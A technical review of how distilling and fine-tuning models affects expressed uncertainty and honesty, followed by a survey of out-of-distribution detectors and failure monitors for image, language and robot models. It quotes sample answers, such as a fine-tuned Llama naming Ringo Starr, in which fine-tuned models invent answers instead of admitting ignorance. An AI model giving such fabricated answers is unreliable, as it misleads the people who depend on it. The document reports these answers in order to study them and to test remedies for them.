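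In the companion study, the researchers also trained models to stop expressing doubt without showing them a solution. They told five models to reason without expressing uncertainty, kept 800 correct answers from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own answers. All five then scored lower on AIME24. The largest model fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, or from 24 correct answers to 13, and one of the weaker models fell from four to two. The test has only 30 problems, but the drop in all five models suggests that training a model not to express doubt can hurt its performance even when the teacher has no extra information.

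However, words of doubt are a poor sign of error for a human reader. When the reasoning models stopped to question a step that had no visible error, their work was wrong only about 24% of the time. A person who reviewed every hesitant answer would mostly be checking sound reasoning. For the model, an unnecessary check uses only some extra tokens, whereas a missed error can make the whole answer wrong.

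### Why the same method helped in chemistry

Self-distillation has also made models' answers both shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues looked most closely at a student-driven version. It quickly raised the score on chemistry questions while shortening the answers, but in mathematics it reduced the DeepSeek model's AIME24 score by about 40% and its AMC23 score by about 15%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems were. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights. The method's developers had held out a tenth of the questions for testing, so the test questions closely resembled the training questions. The mathematics set had 14,000 varied problems, and the tests included kinds of problem that were missing from the training set.

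To test this explanation, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on sets of 1 to 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind ordinary reinforcement learning even on the training problems. On the separate mathematics tests, self-distillation did the most harm when the training set was smallest.

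A developer with a narrow training set would therefore see higher scores and lower running costs while the model's performance was falling most on unfamiliar problems. The chemistry result is a real gain on common inputs, but the test used the same six types of question, so it does not show how well the shorter reasoning would work on an unfamiliar kind of chemistry problem.

### Doubt that may remain inside the model

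A model that writes fewer words of doubt may be no less uncertain internally. Kim and colleagues only counted words, so they could not tell whether the network still computes something that distinguishes questions it can answer from those it cannot. Two other studies looked for such a signal after fine-tuning and reached different conclusions.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on sets of new facts. Before fine-tuning, both models declined questions about things they could not know. After full fine-tuning, human judges found that neither model admitted ignorance on any of the unanswerable test questions. For example, the researchers asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The answer was Pope Francis, who died too recently for Llama to know about it. The original model replied that it had no information. The fully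 fine-tuned version answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", and a version fine-tuned with low-rank adapters named Ringo Starr.

Shen and colleagues also plotted the model's internal activations for questions about well-known facts and questions about invented people. The two sets of activations formed separate groups before fine-tuning but overlapped afterwards, which suggests that the model had stopped distinguishing between the two kinds of question.

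Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, conclude the opposite, that a fine-tuned model can still detect questions it cannot answer but has become worse at saying so. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a question-answering dataset, after which it more often invented answers to unanswerable questions. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's activations. The probe still worked well after fine-tuning, and so did one trained on the original model's activations and applied to the fine-tuned model without adjustment. Only 60 training updates on examples of honest answers restored much of the lost behaviour.

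The two findings may be compatible. Shen and colleagues plot activations along only a few directions, so a probe could still find a difference in a direction they left out. They also trained their models until the models reproduced the new facts almost perfectly, which may have done more damage. However, a probe may rely on the wording of unanswerable questions and detect nothing about the model's knowledge.

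Both teams preserved or restored some of the lost honesty. Shen and colleagues froze most of the weights during fine-tuning. They also replaced the real names in training questions with invented ones and penalised changes in the model's responses to these altered questions. The models then replied that they did not know the answer to 95% to 100% of the unanswerable questions, and they still learned the new facts.

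Shi and colleagues repaired a fine-tuned model by returning selected weights to their earlier values, with small corrections. They scored it by subtracting its refusal rate on answerable questions from its refusal rate on unanswerable ones, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything. The repair raised this score from 14 to 36 points on questions about things that do not exist, but lowered it from 23 to 18 on questions with a false premise, where the model's refusals became less selective.

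## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: methods and limits

A developer who cannot trust a narrowed model's confidence can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Most detectors reuse numbers that the model computes anyway, so they add little to the running cost. They work as follows:

1. A formula turns each input into an OOD score, which should be higher for less familiar inputs.
2. The developer computes the score for held-out familiar inputs and sets a threshold that most of them, typically 95%, do not exceed.
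3. In use, the system flags every input whose score exceeds the threshold.

The developer can set the threshold without any unfamiliar examples, but this only determines how many familiar inputs the system will flag by mistake. The share of unfamiliar inputs it catches depends on what those inputs are.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers test detectors on images or text from outside the training data. Their most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

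AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all possible thresholds, but a system in use has only one. Papers therefore also report FPR95 (FPR stands for "false positive rate"), the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The name can mislead because researchers usually treat "familiar" as the positive result, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector missed. The false alarms are the 5% of familiar inputs that it flags.

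AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how often unfamiliar inputs occur, but the share of alarms that are correct does. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and FPR95 is 33%, then among 100,000 inputs the detector flags 67 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so only about 1.3% of its alarms are correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warn in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much more common than the other.

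### Scores from the model's outputs

The detector that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's confidence in its top answer:

score = 1 − largest class probability

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to look for low confidence, since a classifier should spread its probability more evenly when a picture fits none of its classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, confidence separated familiar pictures from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. This can work even when confidence on unfamiliar inputs is misleadingly high. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, and AUROC was 0.90. Confidence was a much weaker signal when unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. For a program that labels parts of speech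 in newspaper text, AUROC on words from blogs was only 0.61.

The energy score uses the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as:

energy = −T × log(sum of exp(z_k / T) over all classes k)

Here z_k is the score of class k, and the temperature T is normally 1. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, not on how high the scores are overall. A photograph that scores 8 for "car", 4 for "truck" and 0 for "carrot" gets a confidence of 98.2%, and so does one that scores 3, −1 and −5. Their energies are −8.02 and −3.02.

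Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of inputs like the training data, so a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. In one of their examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 100% confidence to a familiar picture and 99% to a photograph of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Across six unfamiliar image collections, using energy instead of confidence reduced average FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On house numbers, energy let fewer images through than confidence did (36% compared with 48%) but had a slightly lower AUROC. *TriScore* (2026) notes that a network may give some classes high scores regardless of the picture, in which case the energy partly reflects the class. To correct for this, it subtracts each class's average score on familiar data before computing the energy.

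### Distance in feature space

A detector can also use the model's features. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced a score based on the Mahalanobis distance. The developer first computes the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages. In its basic form, the score for an input with features h is the squared distance to the nearest class:

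score = smallest value over all classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The covariance matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A difference of 2 from the class average adds 1 to the score if it is in the first feature and 16 if it is in the second. An input far from every class gets a high score even if the output layer gives one class nearly all the probability.

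### Likelihood under a generative model

Another approach is to train a generative model, which estimates the probability density p(x) of an input x under the training distribution:

score = −log p(x)

The likelihood that a generative model assigns to an input can be a very poor test of familiarity, although it seems the most direct one. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concludes that likelihoods alone cannot identify inputs like the training data, and suggests that the models capture low-level statistics more than the content of a picture. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in autoregressive models, which predict an input piece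 by piece.

A more accurate generative model is not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar ones follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model that matches the familiar distribution exactly ranks inputs as more unfamiliar the further they are from 0, which works out to an AUROC of about 0.86. A model with its mean far below 0 fits the familiar data badly, but it ranks higher numbers as more unfamiliar and reaches 0.92. The best ranking depends on the ratio of an input's likelihood under the unfamiliar distribution to its likelihood under the familiar one, and a model of familiar data estimates only the second.

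A low likelihood can also mean that an input is rare rather than unfamiliar. Suppose half the training pictures show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds. If the model learns how common each breed is, it will give a typical dog a likelihood 100 times lower than a typical cat's, although both are familiar. A developer worried about scarce training examples might still want to know which inputs have low likelihoods for this reason, but that would not help to detect other kinds of animal.

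### Training on outliers and combining models

A developer can also train the classifier to be unsure about inputs outside its classes, as Hein and colleagues did with random noise. Outlier exposure does the same with a separate collection of unfamiliar examples, called outliers:

loss = ordinary loss on familiar data + α × average over outliers of (mismatch with equal probabilities for all classes)

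In a related method, Liu and colleagues trained the network to give outliers a higher energy. Training with outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images lowered average FPR95 on their CIFAR-10 tests from 33% to 3%. But *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training data from the chosen outliers. The method's performance on other unfamiliar inputs depends on how closely they resemble those outliers.

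Li and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers in an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. It could detect bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Outlier exposure can also make a model worse at recognising unusual versions of familiar classes, such as blurred or noisy images. In another of their experiments, it reduced accuracy on such images by over 10%.

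Ensembles can detect unfamiliar inputs without needing outliers to train on. They average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, which lowers the combined confidence where the networks disagree. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects a shortage of familiar data, so it shrinks as more is collected, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. To show this, they trained the output layer of a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks and estimated the range of weights compatible with the data. With more training data, the range narrowed and detection got worse until it was close to that of a single model. The features were fixed and the range was approximate, so the effect may be weaker in an ensemble of whole networks.

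### Uncertain labels, unusual features and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues' main objection is that no detector built on a classifier trained only on familiar classes directly measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence and energy measure the classifier's certainty about the label, and feature distance measures how unusual the features are. An unfamiliar input may have ordinary features and receive a label with high certainty, so these detectors can miss it.

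A network trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) recognised them with 95% accuracy. When it was tested on dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Features that separate animals from vehicles were enough for the network's task, so it did not have to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

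Detectors also often mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier rightly divides its probability among them. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with unfamiliar ones, scores based on the classifier's outputs had an AUROC of only about 0.6. With all of ImageNet as the familiar data, maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 models and three unfamiliar collections. Energy and two similar scores also had average FPR95s of more than 60%.

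To see how much of the failure lay in the features themselves, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of labelled familiar and unfamiliar images. Ordinary detectors don't have these labels. The oracle still could not clearly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from other classes. Its AUROC was below 0.95 even with the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data.

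A linear classifier can only divide the features with a flat boundary, and a curved boundary might do better, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this remaining error irreducible for any method based on the features. But the best of six standard scores always did worse than the oracle, so the oracle's error understates the practical problem.

Much of the additional error came from features that did not help distinguish the unfamiliar images. When the researchers used those images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that were best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A developer therefore cannot know which directions to keep without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

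### What narrowing leaves for a detector

A detector that uses only a model's features and outputs cannot recover information that they lack. For example, NoScope's small network has to tell a bus from an empty street. If its training does not reward features that respond to horses, a horse in the road may produce the same features and outputs as an empty street. No formula or threshold applied to them would then reveal the horse. Specialising a model can therefore cause an error on a rare input and also remove the information needed to detect that error.

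The risk is probably greatest for small student models that start from random weights. A fine-tuned model starts with broad features and may keep many of them, as Mai and colleagues found for classes absent from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' dog experiment supports the mechanism, but it does not measure how much detection ability narrowing removes, because it did not compare a broad model with a narrowed version of the same model.

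In one comparison using maximum softmax probability as the score, a small network trained on ImageNet alone wrongly classed 83% of the unfamiliar pictures in ImageNet-OOD as familiar. The largest network with internet-scale pretraining still misclassed 56%. The networks differed in both size and training data, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

A developer can avoid the loss by running the detector on the original model's features, though this gives up some of the savings from narrowing. The student's narrowness can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. Salehi and colleagues' survey includes methods that train a student to imitate a teacher on normal images only, then flag an image if the two models' outputs or internal signals differ too much. Some monitors for fine-tuned language models similarly compare the model with its original version. All of these methods need the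 larger model to run at least some of the time.

### Predicting errors instead of novelty

The best argument for confidence scores is that the goal is often to detect wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated these as separate tasks from the start. The table shows how the two tasks differ for a classifier trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

| Input | Model's answer | Should a novelty detector flag it? | Should an error predictor flag it? |
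|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | Cat | No | No |
| Badly lit photograph of a cat, of a kind in the training data | Truck | No | Yes |
| Pencil drawing of a cat | Cat | Yes | No |
| Photograph of a dog | Cat | Yes | Yes |

If a system flagged novel inputs for a person to check, it would waste that person's time on the drawing and miss the badly lit cat. A model's confidence can predict its errors fairly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that, on ordinary test images, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. But its average precision in finding errors on CIFAR-10 was only 43%, because just 5% of the answers were wrong and many correct ones also had low confidence.

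This distinction weakens some of Li and colleagues' evidence. They tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs based on image captions as unfamiliar inputs. About 95% of the pairs passed as familiar. But the task was the same and only the source of the sentences had changed, so the model may have answered many of them correctly. FPR95 counts every accepted pair as a failure, even if the model answered it correctly. Li and colleagues advise developers to decide whether they want a model to handle such changes or to flag them.

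The defence does not help with the dog. The classifier has no correct answer to give, so both kinds of detector should flag the dog, and both miss it if the classifier confidently answers "cat". Hendrycks and Gimpel's error tests also used data like the training data, where most errors are on common inputs. They do not measure how well confidence predicts errors on rare inputs, and the overconfidence of the tuned CLIP models on new classes suggests that it may predict those errors much less well.

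### Broad features and recent benchmark results

CLIP gives a better indication of what broad features can do. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, used it without further training. They computed CLIP's confidence in its top answer at several layers of the network and averaged the results. They chose the combination of layers whose scores on unlabelled familiar images were most concentrated, so they needed no unfamiliar examples.

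With ImageNet as the familiar data, this reduced average FPR95 over four unfamiliar collections from 42.3% to 30.7%. The best earlier method tested reached 33.1%. FPR95 fell from 57% to 26% on textures but rose from 37% to 46% on one collection of scenes. Adding layers made little difference in ordinary supervised networks of a similar design, and adding too many made a larger CLIP model worse.

Some of these pictures may be unfamiliar only in that they fall outside the list of classes, since CLIP's web data probably included similar ones. Li and colleagues found that detection of ImageNet-OOD pictures improved sharply when a model's pretraining included the larger collection those pictures come from. This is encouraging for a developer who narrows a pretrained model, because many inputs missing from the narrowing data will have appeared in pretraining. It is weaker evidence about inputs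 that appeared in neither.

High benchmark scores can also come from a flaw in the tests. Researchers train some detectors on part of an unfamiliar dataset and test them on the rest. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show that such a detector may learn to recognise that dataset without getting better at recognising unfamiliar inputs in general. They compared the usual test with one that used different unfamiliar datasets for training and testing.

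As a reference they used VarRatio, a score that needs no unfamiliar data. With d as the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class, it is:

score = log(smallest d) − log(variance of d across classes)

The table gives average AUROC, in per cent, for 11 ImageNet networks and six designs trained on CIFAR-100.

| Detector | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
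|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing learned | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| Learned from 13 summary values | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Learned from all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that learned from all the features looked best in the usual test but did worse than VarRatio on a new dataset. On ImageNet, it kept only about a quarter of its apparent gain. The usual test is much like Li and colleagues' oracle, and the result of almost 99% on ImageNet shows that the features contained most of the information needed to recognise those datasets. The detector transferred poorly because the useful directions differed between datasets, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found.

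Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no such inflation. A developer can therefore tune a simple score on some unfamiliar data, but should test any detector with more adjustable parameters on an entire dataset it has not seen. Lee and Kang also found that the gap shrank, but did not disappear, as the detector was trained on more unfamiliar datasets.

### What theory rules out

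No detector can work for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, from work first published in 2022) studies methods that learn from familiar data alone. It defines detection as learnable if a single method, given enough data, gets as close as desired to the best available rule, whichever permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions it faces.

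Detection is not learnable without restrictions on the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the two can overlap. Suppose heavily blurred frames occur in both. The best rule accepts these frames if unfamiliar inputs are rare and flags them if unfamiliar inputs are common. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they provide no evidence of how common such inputs are.

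Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable under three conditions:

- For every possible input, the method has some rule available that would flag it.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs its rules can accept as familiar.
- Its set of rules has a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way.

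Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees that they can learn standard classification tasks. It does not guarantee that they can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, because a finite set of familiar examples does not determine where the familiar region ends. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC.

These results concern the worst case, and Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable. One is that the number of possible inputs is finite and the set of rules is rich enough. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but it is so large that this is little practical help. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers need different detectors for different settings.

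Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that detection is not always learnable when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions are separate, even if the method may use any rule and the amount of data it needs may vary from case to case. Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The method can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts almost all familiar ones. Detection is also learnable without a fixed gap if the probability density of either distribution changes smoothly enough.

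The number of examples needed to fill the familiar region can rise steeply with the number of dimensions. If τ is a tenth of the region's width, it may take around ten examples in one dimension and ten billion in ten. This favours narrow domains, since pictures from one fixed camera vary in fewer ways than photographs from the web. But a detector that measures distance between features also needs a gap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues' three-class network gave photographs of dogs and cats almost the same features, even though the photographs differ. Narrowing a model can therefore make the familiar region easier to fill with examples while removing the gap that separates it from unfamiliar inputs.

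## Monitors for fine-tuned language models and robot policies

Fine-tuning can make a language model easier to monitor if the developer keeps the original model for comparison. Training on legal documents, for example, should raise the probability that the model assigns to a lease. If a text is no more probable under the fine-tuned model than under the original, it probably comes from outside the fine-tuning domain. Robot policies are harder to monitor because a robot may cope with an unfamiliar scene yet drop a cup in a familiar one.

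### Comparing a model with its base

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use this comparison as an OOD score. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the tokens before it. In logarithms, the score is:

score = log(probability under the base) − log(probability under the fine-tuned model)

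Suppose that 95% of held-out legal texts score below −10, which becomes the threshold. The figures below are illustrative.

| Text | Log probability, base | Log probability, fine-tuned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease clause, 40 tokens | −100 | −60 | −40 |
| Line from a recipe, 8 tokens | −24 | −28 | 4 |

The system flags the recipe because 4 is above the threshold. The fine-tuned model's log-probability alone would have wrongly made the recipe (−28) look more familiar than the lease clause (−60), because the recipe is shorter and every extra token lowers a text's probability. The ratio compares two models on the same text, which removes much of the effect of length.

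Li and colleagues pointed out that a model of familiar data cannot estimate how likely an input is among unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues use the base model for that estimate, an approach that assumes unfamiliar inputs will be ordinary language. The table gives AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short extracts from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
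| Five types of request to a digital assistant | Requests about weather and restaurants | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| 150 types of request | Requests of other types | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

In the first row, likelihood alone almost always ranked the two kinds of text in the wrong order, because the film extracts were much shorter. The ratio did worse than likelihood only on spam in text messages and in one other email collection. Spammers often misspell words deliberately to get past filters, so the base model fits their messages poorly too. When the researchers fine-tuned the reference model on spam, the ratio separated the text messages almost perfectly, but this fine-tuning requires examples of what the monitor should catch.

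The ratio performed worse on short questions. General-knowledge questions should be unfamiliar to MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, but the ratio computed on the question alone gave an AUROC of only 0.13 on one set of yes-or-no questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the questions' brevity. The training method may also be a reason. Developers often train such models to predict only the answers, in which case fine-tuning would not be expected to make familiar questions much more probable.

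The researchers therefore let the model answer first and scored the answer. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated that 60% of states have them and concluded "The answer is: 30". Scoring the answer by itself raised AUROC to 0.61, and scoring its probability given the question raised it to 0.75. But on a model fine-tuned for law, the same two methods gave AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.13. A developer would need to test both methods on some unfamiliar questions to find out which one works.

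### Features before and after fine-tuning

A monitor that measures distances between features can take them from either the base model or the fine-tuned model. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared the two for RoBERTa, an older language model, fine-tuned as a classifier. The table gives AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Base features | Fine-tuned features |
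|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Film reviews | Film reviews from another collection | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| News on some topics | News on other topics | 0.550 | 0.877 |

The base model places texts from one domain close together, so texts from another domain stand out, but news on a new topic sits among the familiar news. Fine-tuning separates the familiar topics into clusters, which makes new topics easier to tell apart from them, but texts from other domains can end up between the clusters. The distance formula also affects the results. When Uppaal and colleagues instead measured the distance to nearby training examples, the base model reached 0.816 on new topics, but the fine-tuned model still did better, at 0.925.

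Longer fine-tuning improved classification but made inputs from other domains harder to detect. With one training method, AUROC on the sentence pairs fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten. Leaving the base model unchanged and training only a new output layer gave an accuracy of only 61% on the task, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. Keeping the base model as a separate monitor avoids this trade-off between accuracy and detection.

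Larger models follow a similar pattern. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. When the models had not been fine-tuned, feature distances detected texts from other domains with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size. The researchers then divided the types of banking request in half, so that questions about transfers might be familiar and questions about balances unfamiliar. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar requests, the Mahalanobis distance missed 57% of unfamiliar ones with the smallest model and 26% with the largest.

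Fine-tuning considerably improved detection within a domain. Continued training did less harm when the model learned to write the class name as text than when it used a new output layer.

These findings are consistent because they concern different kinds of shift. Base features are better for detecting a change of domain, while fine-tuned features are better for detecting a new class within the same domain. New classes are probably more common than domain changes in a narrow product, since people mostly ask a banking assistant about banking. A change of domain also doesn't always cause errors. For example, a classifier trained on one collection of film reviews may correctly judge many reviews from another.

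### Averages that hide unfamiliar words

For summarisation and translation, a monitor has to reduce a whole sequence of token features to one score. Earlier methods average the features first, which can hide what is unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens, whose features are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts and near (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in unfamiliar ones. Both pairs average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

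AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction w, the weight of a token with features z is:

weight = exp(β × w·z) / (sum of exp(β × w·z) over all tokens in the text)

At β = 0, this is the ordinary average. At a high β, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the largest w·z. If w = (1, 1), the familiar tokens have w·z values of 2 and −2, so their weighted average is close to 2, whereas both unfamiliar tokens have a value of 0. AP-OOD computes the same quantity for the training data, squares the difference between the two and adds up the results over many directions. It learns these directions from familiar text alone, though examples of unfamiliar text can improve them.

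Hofmann and colleagues applied this to PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news. Such a model can fail strangely on another publisher's articles. Earlier researchers found that it often output "All images are copyrighted" for CNN articles. The table shows FPR95, the percentage of unfamiliar texts that the monitor accepts. Deep SVDD, another learned distance, had the best average of the earlier methods that used input features.

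| Unfamiliar text | Mahalanobis | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2 | 74.2 | 12.9 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 64.0 | 36.1 | 5.8 |
| Reddit posts | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Casual conversations | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 39.7 | 27.8 | 4.7 |

The gain came from news, which is closest to the training data. All three methods already caught almost every Reddit post and conversation.

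Translation from English to French was much harder. AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for a score based on the probability of the translation. It accepted 26% of texts about information technology, but 88% of legal texts and 94% of one set of news articles. Accepting some of these texts may be harmless, because the model may still translate them well. Hofmann and colleagues caution that a method that succeeds on particular datasets may not be able to detect unfamiliar text in general.

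### Two warning signs in a robot's plans

A vision-language-action model is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many of these policies plan a series of actions, carry out the first few and then make a new plan. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) monitors such policies after fine-tuning, using two scores that require no examples of failure.

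One score is based on the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer features and those from the fine-tuning data. The score is the largest distance over all the actions in the plan, so one unusual action can trigger an alarm. The policies in the study generate actions from random noise, which also affects the features. The monitor uses the same noise every time so that changes in the score come only from what the robot observes.

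The other score measures how far a new plan departs from the unexecuted part of the old one. For each direction of movement, it is:

disagreement = average distance between the two plans / range of movement in the new plan

Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 cm at the next three steps, and the new one puts it at 10, 12 and 14. The plans differ by 1 cm on average and the new plan covers 4 cm, so the score is 0.25. During a delicate movement that covers only half a centimetre, the same 1 cm difference would give a score of 2.

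A policy may have good reason to change its plan once, so the monitor smooths this score:

new smoothed score = 0.9 × old smoothed score + 0.1 × current disagreement

Smoothing delays the disagreement score. If disagreement jumps from zero to a constant level, the smoothed score takes seven plans to pass half that level. The feature distance needs no smoothing, so it can respond sooner. It can also detect an unfamiliar situation even when the robot is moving smoothly.

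Seligmann and colleagues tested two policies on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each. The table shows three of the tasks. Blocks requires precision, Drawer has many stages, and Cups allows several ways to succeed. The first three number columns give the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect monitor. The last column combines accuracy with detection time, and lower values mean more accurate and earlier detection.

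| Task and policy | Plan disagreement | Feature distance | Alarm from either | Delay measure, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The combined monitor was best in only two of these six cases but never worst, which matters to a developer who does not know how a policy will fail. The results do not show which policy is easier to monitor, because the area also depends on the share of runs that fail, which can differ between policies. Several competing monitors performed similarly, but they needed 32 sampled plans at each step, which was too slow for real-time control.

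### Learning from failed runs

Distance from the training data measures how new an input is, but a capable robot may handle a new object without difficulty. *SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network on successful and failed runs of several tasks to predict failure from the policy's internal features. For one policy, a plot of these features showed failing runs from different tasks moving into the same region. In one run, this happened when the robot dropped a pot.

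The monitor was tested on tasks it was trained on and on held-out tasks. The table gives AUROC in per cent, first averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator and then for SimplerEnv, the simulator where the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance dropped most.

| Monitor | Average, seen tasks | Average, unseen tasks | SimplerEnv, seen | SimplerEnv, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.28 | 67.45 | 88.42 | 52.84 |
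| Distance to nearest successful examples | 81.28 | 73.93 | 90.19 | 71.32 |
| SAFE, simplest version | 81.43 | 78.00 | 89.50 | 84.82 |

Training the monitor on failures hardly helped on seen tasks. It did help on unseen tasks, where the Mahalanobis distance was little better than guessing in SimplerEnv. In the other simulator, LIBERO, developers had already fine-tuned the policies on the benchmark that supplied the unseen tasks, so those tasks were probably new only to the monitor.

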